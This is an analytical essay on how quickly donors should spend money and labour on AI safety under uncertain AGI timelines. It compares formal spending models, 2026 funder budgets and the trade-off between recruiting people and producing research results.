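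#### Would wealth still be useful after the deadline?

The 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raised two dangers for a patient fund. Humanity could destroy itself first, or become so rich that the gift hardly matters. The second is easy to forget when choosing the hazard rate, h. A 20% chance of extinction per century is only about 0.2% a year, far below the 1.5% at which the formula gives a positive spending rate. But h has to include every way the question could be settled, including the good ones, because money saved for AI safety is also too late if AI arrives and everything goes well.

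A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes Mowshowitz making this objection. Mowshowitz argues that donors who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, should spend as fast as possible to make it go well. He thinks that afterwards people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of funding.

MacAskill and Davidson reply that AGI isn't a hard deadline for spending. They argue that most philanthropic money should be used during the intelligence explosion, when donors could hire AI systems to work on problems such as biological defence. Another commenter on the Manifund post attributes the disagreement to the weight MacAskill gives to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Money could still improve those futures after it is too late to prevent an AI takeover. For a donor whose main aim is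 to prevent a takeover, Mowshowitz's objection is stronger.

### If AI investments grow fastest near the deadline

The formula treats the return as fixed and unrelated to the deadline, but shares in AI companies may rise most when powerful AI is close. MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. With a = 0.3, ten times as much money buys twice as much research, so postponing the whole plan for four years to get a tenfold gain would be worthwhile if the chance of the deadline arriving in those years was below about one half.

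A reader of Manifund's post doubts that such returns are available. The reader says that if they were so easy to get, everyone in MacAskill's position should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. But even if AI shares are fairly priced, they could be useful if money can do more when the deadline is early, since that is also when the shares pay off best.

The difficulty is that the money arrives when little time is left. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares and three years until the deadline, and the shares rise tenfold just before the final year. With a = 0.3 and spending in millions of dollars, the plans compare as follows.

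| Plan | Research produced |
|---|---|
| Sell the shares now and spend a third each year | 8.6 |
| Wait, then spend $1 billion in the final year | 7.9 |
| Spend $20 million in each of the first two years, then $600 million | 11.7 |

Even with a tenfold gain, the best plan is still to spend about 40% of the original capital before the rise and keep the rest invested, because a billion dollars is hard to use in one year. If returns diminish much more slowly, with a = 0.7, waiting produces 126 units compared with 35 for even spending, and the best plan is to spend less than 1% of the original capital before the rise.

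MacAskill's argument depends on how well donors can use very large sums at short notice. He expects AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck that limits organisations today, but he worries that good philanthropy may need a series of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up. In the draft that Manifund discusses, he suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund proposes 30–50%.

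Manifund also argues that other donors own AI shares. In its example, a donor with $1 billion can provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others plan to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. The donor's fraction of the funding falls because other people's wealth, which they can't yet sell, becomes available for giving. Rising share prices don't cause the drop, since they multiply both sums by ten.

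*On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a Sunday Times interview in which MacAskill expects "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the next year, after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. If the new donors fund the same projects, a dollar given before they arrive is worth more than one given afterwards. If they neglect some kinds of work, a patient donor can save money to fund it.

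Whether to wait also depends on how much good work is ready for funding. MacAskill estimates that current opportunities could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replies that American politics alone could absorb more, with $20 billion going into the 2026 election, though that total is weak evidence of what another dollar would achieve. According to Forethought, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This makes sense, because a small gift can go to the best project available now without filling its funding gap.

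### When other funders spend first

Most causes have more than one funder. In his later paper, Trammell considers two funders, one more patient than the other, who care about the same public good, such as published safety research, and who value total spending regardless of who pays. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. The patient funder saves at first because early work already gets more than it would choose to spend, and the impatient funder has no reason to save because it knows the patient funder will pay later.

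For example, suppose the two funders have equal capital, a is 0.3 and the return is 5%. The impatient funder thinks the hazard rate is 10%, and the patient one thinks it is 3%. Alone, they would spend 12% and 2% of their capital a year. When both are funding, the impatient one starts by spending about 18% of its capital a year and runs out after 9.6 years, and the patient one spends nothing until then. Total spending then drops by about 60%. If both had to commit to a plan at the start, the patient funder would take over after 15.6 years. Without that commitment, the impatient funder can make this happen sooner by spending quickly, because the patient funder's best response is to take over once the impatient one's money is gone.

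Whether early work is underfunded depends on who is right about the hazard rate. If the rate is 3%, the two funders together start by spending about four times too much. If it is 10%, they start by spending about a quarter too little, and the deadline has a 62% chance of arriving before the patient funder spends anything.

The patient funder's reason for waiting also depends on someone else spending. Trammell finds that if the impatient funder can't spend faster than a certain rate, for instance because it can't borrow against future donations, a patient funder with a large enough share of the capital should start spending immediately. In the example above, with a spending limit of 12% a year, that share is about 82%. A donor who provides nearly all the money for a neglected risk therefore can't justify waiting on the grounds that other funders are spending.

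Minimum payout rules hurt small patient funders most. In the 3% case, a sole funder would give up about 24% of its capital to escape a 5% minimum. Trammell finds that a patient funder with a tiny share of the total would give up nearly all of its capital, because the rule stops it from saving for a distant period when nobody else will be spending.

The funders can also do better by cooperating. Trammell shows that they can sustain any feasible outcome that both prefer to the simple equilibrium, as long as each can see what the other spends and would go back to acting alone if the other broke the agreement. For example, the patient funder could share the cost of early work while the impatient one keeps some money for later. His 2020 paper also considers subsidies that a wealthy enough patient funder could pay its partners to spend later.

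Agreements between donors matter more when many donors hear the same advice. One patient donor can safely wait while others pay for urgent work, but if all the large donors wait, nobody is left to fund it.

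## What yearly spending rate do the detailed models recommend?

Two models extend the simple spending rule by letting the hazard rate and the value of further research change. In both, a funder should spend faster if the deadline is closer, but the recommended rates differ. In the cases Michael Dickens reports, the funder never spends more than 5% of its capital a year. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder usually spends between 5% and 35% a year.

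### One decision per decade

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and everyone dies unless researchers have done enough safety work by then. Nobody knows how much is enough. Once per decade, the funder chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The model covers two centuries, so the funder makes 20 decisions. Yearly decisions would have given Dickens's software too many variables to handle.

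The deadline and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. A forecast with a median of 30 years can include a 5% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years. The hazard rate rises and then falls, and so does the best spending rate.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| One decade away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
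| About 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year, within a few decades of the median |
| A century away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The simple rule gives a higher rate, about 8% a year, when the median deadline is ten years away. That median implies a constant hazard of 6.9% a year, and the calculation assumes a 5% return and a = 0.3. Part of the difference probably comes from what happens to money still unspent when AGI arrives.

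### Why leftover money lowers the rate

The simple rule gives leftover money no value. In Dickens's model, the funder can spend it on other good things if AGI is safe, which is worth the logarithm of the remaining capital. Extinction has a value of zero. Each dollar spent on research makes survival more likely but leaves less to spend afterwards.

In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value. As a result, the funder spent a much larger share of its capital each decade, and under some conditions spent everything at a certain point. He worried that this made the question trivial, since a funder with only one thing to buy will obviously buy a lot of it.

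A one-decision example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a funder has $1 billion. Spending $100 million gives a 50% chance of safe AGI, and each doubling of that amount adds 5 percentage points. If leftover money is worthless, the funder should spend everything, which gives a chance of about 67%. If leftover money has logarithmic value and the funder counts it in millions of dollars, it should spend only 43%, which gives a chance of about 61%.

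But if the funder counts the same money in dollars, it should spend 69%. The logarithm of a billion is three times the logarithm of a thousand, so survival is worth more relative to extinction, which still counts as zero. Choosing a unit therefore means judging how bad extinction is, and this kind of model can't give a reliable spending rate until someone makes that judgement deliberately. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz that philanthropic money will hardly matter after a good outcome should prefer the earlier draft and spend faster.

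Dickens calls this a toy model. It assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and that humanity faces only one possible extinction event. He tried models with a continuing risk, which he found more realistic, but couldn't solve them. He presents the result mainly as a check on the intuition that earlier deadlines call for faster spending. In a comment he guessed, with more than 50% confidence, that people focused on the long-term future were spending too slowly.

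### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer also assume a single funder, but theirs cares only about whether AGI goes well and can buy two things. *Research* is the ability to make AGI safe for someone who already controls the system. *Influence* is control over how AGI gets built, through personal contacts or government policy, for example. With the default settings, the yearly changes in money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are:

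- change in M = rM − x − y
- change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x is the year's spending on research and y is the year's spending on influence. The funder starts with $4 billion, and the growth rate r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The initial rate is high because it includes new donors joining the community as well as investment returns.

Research spending has the same exponent, 0.3, as in the earlier examples of the simple rule. The exponent for influence is lower, so doubling that budget produces only 15% more influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes, while influence loses 25% a year and halves in less than three years, because the companies where the funder has contacts may fall behind. Because of the term I^0.3, people who already have influence can get more of it for less money. But influence also becomes more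 expensive over time, because the factor c, which measures how much influence a given sum buys, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02 as more groups compete to shape AI.

The model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight γ sets how important research is, and ρ sets how well research and influence can replace each other. Suppose the two have equal weight and a community has 100 units of research but only 1 of influence. Its preparedness is 50.5 if they are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), about 21 at the default ρ of 0.3, and 1 if neither can replace the other.

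The chance of success if AGI arrives at that point is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + exp(−l(S − S₀))).

S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder then chooses x and y in every year to maximise the sum, over all possible dates t, of

Q(t) × p(t) × exp(−dt),

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at t. The discount rate d covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. At the default of 2%, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022.

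### What the model recommends

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. The first number in each cell is the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The second is the gain in the objective compared with spending 4% of capital a year indefinitely.

| Difficulty, with the chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
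|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 25% | 25% / 38% | 18% / 18% | 15% / 12% |
| Medium, 10% | 30% / 39% | 12% / 15% | 10% / 12% |
| Hard, 4% | 35% / 12% | 6–8% / 6% | 5–9% / 2% |

The two ranges reflect conflicting figures in Cook and Corlouer. For the hard problem with a 2050 median, they report about 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. For the medium problem with a 2040 median, they put the gain at around 30% in their discussion, twice the figure in their results. In every case, research and influence each get roughly half the money.

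Spending 4% a year is an easy plan to beat when capital is growing by up to 20%. A better comparison is a plan that spends exactly what the capital earns, which keeps the total constant. The best plan is usually 5–15% better than this one. The gain is at the top of this range for the hard problem with a 2030 median, where the funder should spend most of its capital quickly.

Cook and Corlouer also found that 50% more starting capital raises the objective by 22%. A 15% gain from better timing is therefore worth about as much as a third more capital, which is over $1 billion for this funder. When the deadline is distant and the problem is hard, timing matters far less, so a funder loses little by spending at a roughly suitable rate.

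### Why difficulty can raise or lower the rate

If the problem is hard rather than easy, the funder should spend faster when the median date for AGI is 2030, but more slowly when it is 2040 or 2050. The likely reason is that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. On an easy problem, the funder is already near the steep part of the curve and needs only 5.5 more units of preparedness for an even chance of success. On a hard problem it needs about 64, and the first unit adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, less than a sixth of what a unit adds at the midpoint. Spreading money over many years may therefore leave a hard problem almost unsolved at every date, so the funder does better to concentrate its money on the period when AGI is most likely to arrive.

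A simplified example produces the same reversal. Suppose AGI will arrive either this decade or next, and preparedness bought in one decade is gone by the next. A funder that spends a share z of its money in a decade gets 20√z units of preparedness, and savings earn nothing. Using Cook and Corlouer's success curves for the easy and hard problems, the best share to spend this decade is:

| | 80% chance of AGI this decade | 20% chance of AGI this decade |
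|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 73% | 27% |
| Hard problem | 99% | 1% |

The funder buys some protection for both decades when the problem is easy, but spends nearly everything on the likelier decade when it is hard. The actual model gives less extreme answers because real research lasts longer than this example assumes and saved money grows.

Other model settings can outweigh the deadline. In the rare case described in the earlier section on saving, Cook and Corlouer's funder should save even though AGI is probably close. Conversely, even if the median AGI date is 2050, the funder should spend quickly if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades fast or is about to become much more expensive. Cook and Corlouer think this possibility deserves more study, because funders can't go back and buy influence at the lower price.

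### Growth, discounting and a late warning

A higher discount rate leads to faster spending, as it does in the simple rule. In the simple rule with a hazard of 10% and a = 0.3, raising the return from 5% to 20% lowers the best spending rate from 12% to about 6%, because unspent money grows faster. Growth has the opposite effect in Cook and Corlouer's model, where slower growth leads to slower spending. This is probably because the chance of success can't go above 100%, so a funder that expects to have more money later than it can use well can afford to spend more of its capital now.

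A larger starting sum has a similar effect. A funder with ten times the capital spends a much larger share of it each year because it can reach the steep part of the curve immediately, while one with a tenth of the capital saves first.

The model can also include a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. The funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of its remaining money before then. They compare two versions with the case of no warning:

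- If the funder can spend 10% of its money over six months, the objective rises by 36%.
- If it can spend 20% over one year, the objective rises by 56%.

These gains are much larger than those from choosing a better yearly rate. They suggest that funders should work out how they would recognise such a warning and have a plan for the money. Before the warning comes, the funder should spend slightly faster than it would if no warning were possible, probably because the warning makes its savings more useful and so works like extra capital.

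The two percentages are less reliable than the rest of the results. Cook assumes that last-minute money buys very little research, and represents this by lowering the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 after the warning. Doubling the research budget then produces only 3.5% more research, compared with 23% before the warning. But changing the exponent also makes the comparison between the two periods depend on the unit of money. If $100 million is entered as 100, it buys about three times as much research in a normal year as during the warning, leaving aside the effect of existing research. If it is entered as 100,000,000, it buys a hundred times as much. The main results don't have this problem because they assume no warning.

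A real warning would also be harder to interpret than the model's warnings, which are never false. A funder that spends all its money after a false alarm would have nothing left for the real deadline.

### How far to trust the rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose the values himself and writes that he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". His 90% interval for the starting capital is $1 billion to $15 billion. His interval for the exponent on research is 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling the research budget might produce anywhere from 7% to 52% more research.

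In Cook and Corlouer's model, nobody does safety research unless the funder pays for it. They consider this the model's biggest weakness, especially for late deadlines. If universities and AI companies do a lot of research anyway, the funder's timing matters much less. The funder also can't delay AGI, for instance by supporting regulation, and the returns to spending never improve as organisations gain experience. The equations have no exact solution, so the software searches for a good plan and may miss the best one.

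The financial inputs soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022 and estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed within weeks, and he lost that fortune. Without it, the capital for AI safety would have been a little under $2 billion instead of $4 billion. In their sensitivity test, halving the capital lowers the objective by about 31%.

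The loss also undermines Cook's estimate of 20% annual growth, which he based on the increase from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same calculation gives about 6%. Lower capital and slower growth both reduce the best spending rate in this model, so if Cook's other assumptions hold, the recommended rates for late 2022 were probably too high.

Cook later added a simulation that draws nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and used it to look for a spending rate that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% until then and about 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these figures are rough too, but for a funder that doesn't know how hard the problem is, they are better guides than any single cell of the table. They are much lower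 than most of the rates for a 2030 median, partly because the simulation includes late warnings and many worlds with later deadlines.

A second version of the model divides activities into those that build capacity, such as skills and trust, and those that use it up to reduce risk immediately. With a median deadline of 2030, the funder should use up 5–10% of its capacity a year, and with a median of 2040 or 2050, at most about 3%. This version gives lower rates because capacity initially grows by 40% a year, which strongly favors waiting.

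Someone applying the 2022 results today should go by the years remaining, not the dates. The three medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away at the time. Ord's 2038 is 12 years away, so for a problem of medium difficulty the recommended rate would be between 12% and 30%. Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 is closer than any case in the table, and the expert panel's median is further away than the last case, where the rate was about 10%. These are only rough readings from an outdated model.

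### What funders are spending in 2026

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year of the capital meant for AI risk. Spending has since risen sharply. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone.

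The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates the budgets of other funders, often from incomplete public information. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its grants and the bulletin's for everything else.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
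| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Including smaller funders, the bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Some money may be counted twice, because funders also give to each other.

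We can't calculate Coefficient Giving's spending rate from these totals alone, because it also depends on how much capital its donors intend for AI safety. A budget of $1 billion would be 5% of that capital if they intend $20 billion, but 35% if they intend a little under $3 billion. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion in committed capital, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of it was for AI. If those figures still held, the 2026 budget would be about a third of the AI money. But its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic, whose value has risen enormously, so the true rate could be much lower.

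Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for speeding up. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and expect organisations that have already grown to use the new money better. Neither model includes the second reason, because in both, returns stay the same however quickly spending grows.

#### How fast can grantmakers spend?

Staff time is now the main limit on Coefficient Giving's work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that finding founders and developing strategy take far more staff time per dollar than other kinds of grantmaking. To free people for this work, Coefficient Giving closed a public call for proposals. It also simplified approvals, so most grants now need active agreement from only one person besides the lead investigator. For example, it approved $10 million for an institute led by the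 mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

Larger grants help too. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A funder that can decide this quickly could also do more with a late warning than Cook assumed, if the recipients can hire people or buy computing power in time.

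#### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest pool of money is barely being spent. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It granted about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets. In the eight months before December 2026, it approved $1 billion, or 0.6%, and had paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

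These percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' rates, because not all the money is for reducing existential risk. OpenAI lists life sciences, jobs and community programmes alongside "AI resilience". The expected $250 million for AI safety is about 0.15% of the foundation's assets. Most of its wealth is also a stake in OpenAI, which may be hard to sell quickly without lowering the price. Still, 5% would be more than $8 billion a year in grants.

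The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Spending the money over five years would take 3% of the foundation's current assets a year, compared with 0.6% over 25 years. That difference could determine whether most of the money for AI resilience is spent before the deadline.

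#### Gifts from AI company staff

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon add much more. The company began trading publicly at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. When employees donate shares, the company matches them with its own.

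Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations, and the share price could fall before anyone sells. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. But even 5% of the founders' pledge would be $5.6 billion, more than five times Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026.

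Cook and Corlouer added a steady flow of new donors to their model and doubted that it would change the recommendations much. That test didn't cover a sudden increase on this scale or a shortage of grantmakers. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. On the fastest current forecasts, that could leave them less than a year to find and fund good projects.

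## Should a group recruit and train first, or produce results first?

Donations reduce a risk only when someone does the work they fund, and training a researcher takes longer than transferring money. A group that already understands the problem can spend this year preparing, by recruiting and training people, or it can do research and policy work itself. Recruiting gives the group more workers later, but they help only if they start before the deadline.

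### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose one person spends a year recruiting and brings in k = 0.3 workers on average, so that ten such years bring in three people. The recruits need d = 2 years before they can contribute, and then they work until the deadline. The chance that the deadline is still ahead when they start is exp(−hd). If the hazard rate h is constant, the expected wait from then on is 1/h years. A year of recruiting therefore yields, on average,

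k × exp(−hd) / h

worker-years before the deadline. Recruiting beats a year of direct work if this is more than 1.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance that recruits start in time | Expected wait after they start | Worker-years from one year of recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20 years | 5.4 |
| 10% | 82% | 10 years | 2.5 |
| 20% | 67% | 5 years | 1.0 |
| 30% | 55% | 3.3 years | 0.55 |

Recruiting and direct work are about equally valuable at a hazard of 20% a year, which means a median wait of three and a half years. At Ord's 4.5%, a year of recruiting would be worth about six years of direct work. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies a hazard above 35% for the next year, so anyone who accepts it should do direct work unless they can recruit much better or faster than assumed here. If recruits were ready in six months instead of two years, the break-even hazard would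 rise to about 26%.

The break-even hazard is the rate at which a group would grow if everyone in it only recruited and new members began recruiting as soon as they were ready, which is about 20% a year. Recruiting first is better as long as the group can grow faster than the hazard rate, because its expected size before the deadline then keeps rising.

At a hazard of 10%, one year of recruiting yields 2.5 expected worker-years. If the recruits spend those years recruiting too, the yield rises to 6, and another round raises it to 15. Each extra round looks worthwhile, so the group never starts the work it is recruiting for. The simple spending rule has the same problem when the hazard rate is too low compared with the investment return.

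#### When results recruit too

People may also join because they admire what a group has done. If a year of direct work brings in 0.1 workers after the same two years, that year is worth 1 + 0.1 × exp(−hd)/h, and recruiting has less of an advantage.

| Workers that a year of direct work attracts | Hazard rate above which direct work wins | Median wait at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.5 years |
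| 0.1 | 15% | 4.7 years |
| 0.2 | 8% | 8.2 years |
| 0.3 or more | Direct work always wins | |

If a group's research attracts as many people as a recruitment drive would, the group has no reason to run the drive. So the choice between recruiting first and producing results first can depend as much on how many people the results would attract as on the deadline.

### People leaving, uneven quality and diminishing returns

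In the example, recruits stay until the deadline. If a tenth of them left each year, they would work for an expected 1/(h + 0.1) years instead of 1/h, and the break-even hazard would fall from 20% to about 13%.

It also assumes that a recruit does as much as the person who recruited her. If recruits do half as much, the break-even hazard is about 12%. But recruits usually vary in how much they do. Suppose nine out of ten do half as much as their recruiter and the tenth founds an organisation that does the work of ten people. The average recruit is then worth 1.45 recruiters. A small group can't count on this average, though, because if it recruits three people, it has only about a one in four chance of finding a founder.

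Diminishing returns make the largest difference. Recruits contribute only if the deadline is fairly late, and by then other people will have done more work too, so each recruit's work adds less. If returns are logarithmic and everyone's total work grows by g a year, h + g replaces h in the formula. The break-even hazard then falls from 20% to 10% with 10% growth, and recruiting at these rates isn't worthwhile at any hazard if growth is 20% or more. Forethought estimated the effective altruism community's growth at 10–25% a year, so this correction could remove most of the case for recruiting.

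Nearsightedness counts on the other side. If an hour of work becomes more valuable each year because people can see more clearly what they need, that yearly percentage increase is subtracted from h + g. Ord's tenfold penalty for early research, spread over 25 years, is about 9% a year, which almost cancels 10% growth in total work.

### Why formal models postpone direct work

Michael Dickens adapted his spending model to labour after a reader of *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* remarked that AI safety was more short of people than money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need in the median case, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the model's optimal plan is to do only capacity-building until 2050, then devote about 30% of each decade's labour to research.

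This version treats labour like money, so a worker who does research disappears afterwards. Dickens tried to correct this by letting research labour shrink by only 3% a year, to allow for people retiring or leaving. The recommendation for the first three decades didn't change. From 2050 to 2080, about 30% of labour per decade would go to research, and after that almost all would go back to capacity-building forever. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

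The long delay follows from the starting assumptions. At 20% a year, labour grows about sixfold in one decade and more than 200-fold in three decades, so a field with 1% of the labour it needs would have more than enough by 2050. If it did research immediately, it would use its labour on a problem it was far from solving. Under this forecast, AGI has only a small chance of arriving in the first decade, and a field with so few people could do little about it anyway.

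With less time, the same assumptions leave the field far short of the labour it needs. Growing 20% a year for the twelve years until Ord's median of 2038 would take it from 1% of that labour to only 9%.

The most doubtful assumption is that growth can continue at 20% for decades. Ord expected double-digit growth only until a movement had reached the people who were easiest to interest. The labour model also leaves out research's ability to attract people, which is the main reason to produce results first.

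#### A model with a limit on growth

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021) treats labour and money together. In the model, a movement can use both for direct work or recruiting. It can also invest its money, hire outsiders, or have members take ordinary jobs and donate their pay (*earning to give*). Some members leave or die each year.

Sempere finds that under plausible assumptions, a patient movement approaches a fixed size, and the shares of its members doing direct work and recruiting settle at constant levels. For example, if 5% of members leave each year and the movement can never recruit more than 500 people a year, it stops growing at 10,000 members, because by then it loses 500 a year.

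Spending on recruiting and on direct work both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so one eventually receives nearly all the money. Sempere calls the outcome "Ponzi-esque" if that is recruiting and "single-minded" if it is direct work. The outcome depends on whether money is better at replacing scarce labour in recruiting or in direct work.

Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft, gives a condition for labour in a slightly different version of the model. If wages keep pace with productivity, the movement should end up putting nearly all its labour into direct work when

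(r − δ)/η > m,

and into recruiting when the inequality is reversed. Here r is the return on investments and δ is the yearly discount rate, which includes the chance that a disaster, value drift or seizure of funds ends the effort. The number η measures how fast the returns to direct work diminish, with η = 1 for logarithmic returns, and m is the rate at which membership changes without any recruiting. With a 5% return, a 1% discount rate and logarithmic returns, the left side is 4%. A movement that loses 5% of its members a year therefore ends up doing direct work. A note in the draft says that Trammell strongly suspected m was negative, in which case direct work would win.

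In the draft, the best amount to spend on recruiting doesn't depend on how rich the movement is. Sempere's tentative explanation is that a movement should keep spending on recruiting until the return falls to what its investments earn, for example from 10% to 6%. But a poor movement can't afford that amount and usually can't borrow, so it should first put nearly all its money into growth.

For AI, the larger problem is that the main results apply only to patient movements. Sempere calls a movement patient if δ is less than r − γη, where γ is the growth of labour productivity. With an investment return (r) of 5%, productivity growth (γ) of 2% and logarithmic returns (η = 1), δ has to be below 3% a year. Ord's 4.5% annual chance that the deadline arrives is already above that. Sempere also notes that the model leaves out both research that makes later work more efficient and a movement's ability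 to lower δ by reducing existential risk, which is the whole purpose of the work here. And the results describe where a movement should end up, so they give little guidance on the next ten years.

Sempere tentatively argues that movements should phase out earning to give as their capital accumulates. Trammell had argued in March 2020 that earning to give was still very valuable because the balance between money and people would fluctuate, but he and Sempere concluded from the model that this argument was wrong. Sempere's suggestion fits the present because AI safety grants are expected to triple in 2026 and grantmakers are short of staff. Another donor on an ordinary salary probably adds less than another capable worker.

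None of these models accounts for direct work attracting new members. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) comes a little closer because it models how many people have heard of a movement and how favourably they view it, and good results could improve both.

### What does a first result add?

Ord accepted some early research because results attract support. Academics may ignore a risk until somebody publishes serious work on it, and he thought early research could earn enough credibility to bring in many mainstream researchers. He also thought a movement would be extremely hard to sustain if its work stayed abstract for a long time.

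Keeping members could be worth more than finding new ones. Suppose a group of ten faces a hazard of 10% and loses one in ten members each year. If a visible success permanently cut departures to one in twenty, the group would gain about 17 expected worker-years. At the original departure rate, a year of recruiting would add only 1.2. The size of the effect is invented, and a single success may not keep people for long. Still, a group with low morale should probably consider whether a visible success would help keep its members before it starts a recruitment drive.

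The best experimental evidence that success attracts support comes from websites. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) boosted randomly chosen projects and people on four sites and followed what happened. Because the choice was random, differences in quality can't explain the results. Healy (2014) describes the designs in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*.

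| Site | Sample | Boost | Later success without the boost / with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects without funding | A donation worth a percentage of the goal | 39% / 70% received money from someone else |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews that the researchers thought very helpful | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 / 14.9 further positive ratings after 14 days |
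| Wikipedia | 521 editors from the most productive 1% | An award | Noticeably fewer / more awards from other editors after a month |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 / 2.32 further signatures after two weeks |

The petition result was not statistically significant. The other three were stronger, and the gaps lasted until the researchers stopped watching.

Increasing the boost added much less than the first donation did. In a second Kickstarter test, other donors later gave to 32% of projects that had received nothing, 74% of those that had received 1% of their goal from one donor, and 87% of those that had received 4% from four donors. The gain from the first donor was clear, but the difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant.

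Two years later, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) tested petitions again. The researchers posted 400 on Change.org, all calling for higher taxes to reduce inequality in a particular US state, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Petitions that started with more signatures attracted very slightly more new ones. The average rose from 0.47 new signatures to 0.81, excluding people who signed several of the petitions. It took about 150 more initial signatures to gain one more new signature. When the researchers included the repeat signers, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

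The petitions tested only whether people are more willing to sign when they see that strangers have already signed. Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that a real campaign also spreads when supporters tell their friends, who probably have more influence than strangers. The low numbers could therefore understate how much an early success helps a movement.

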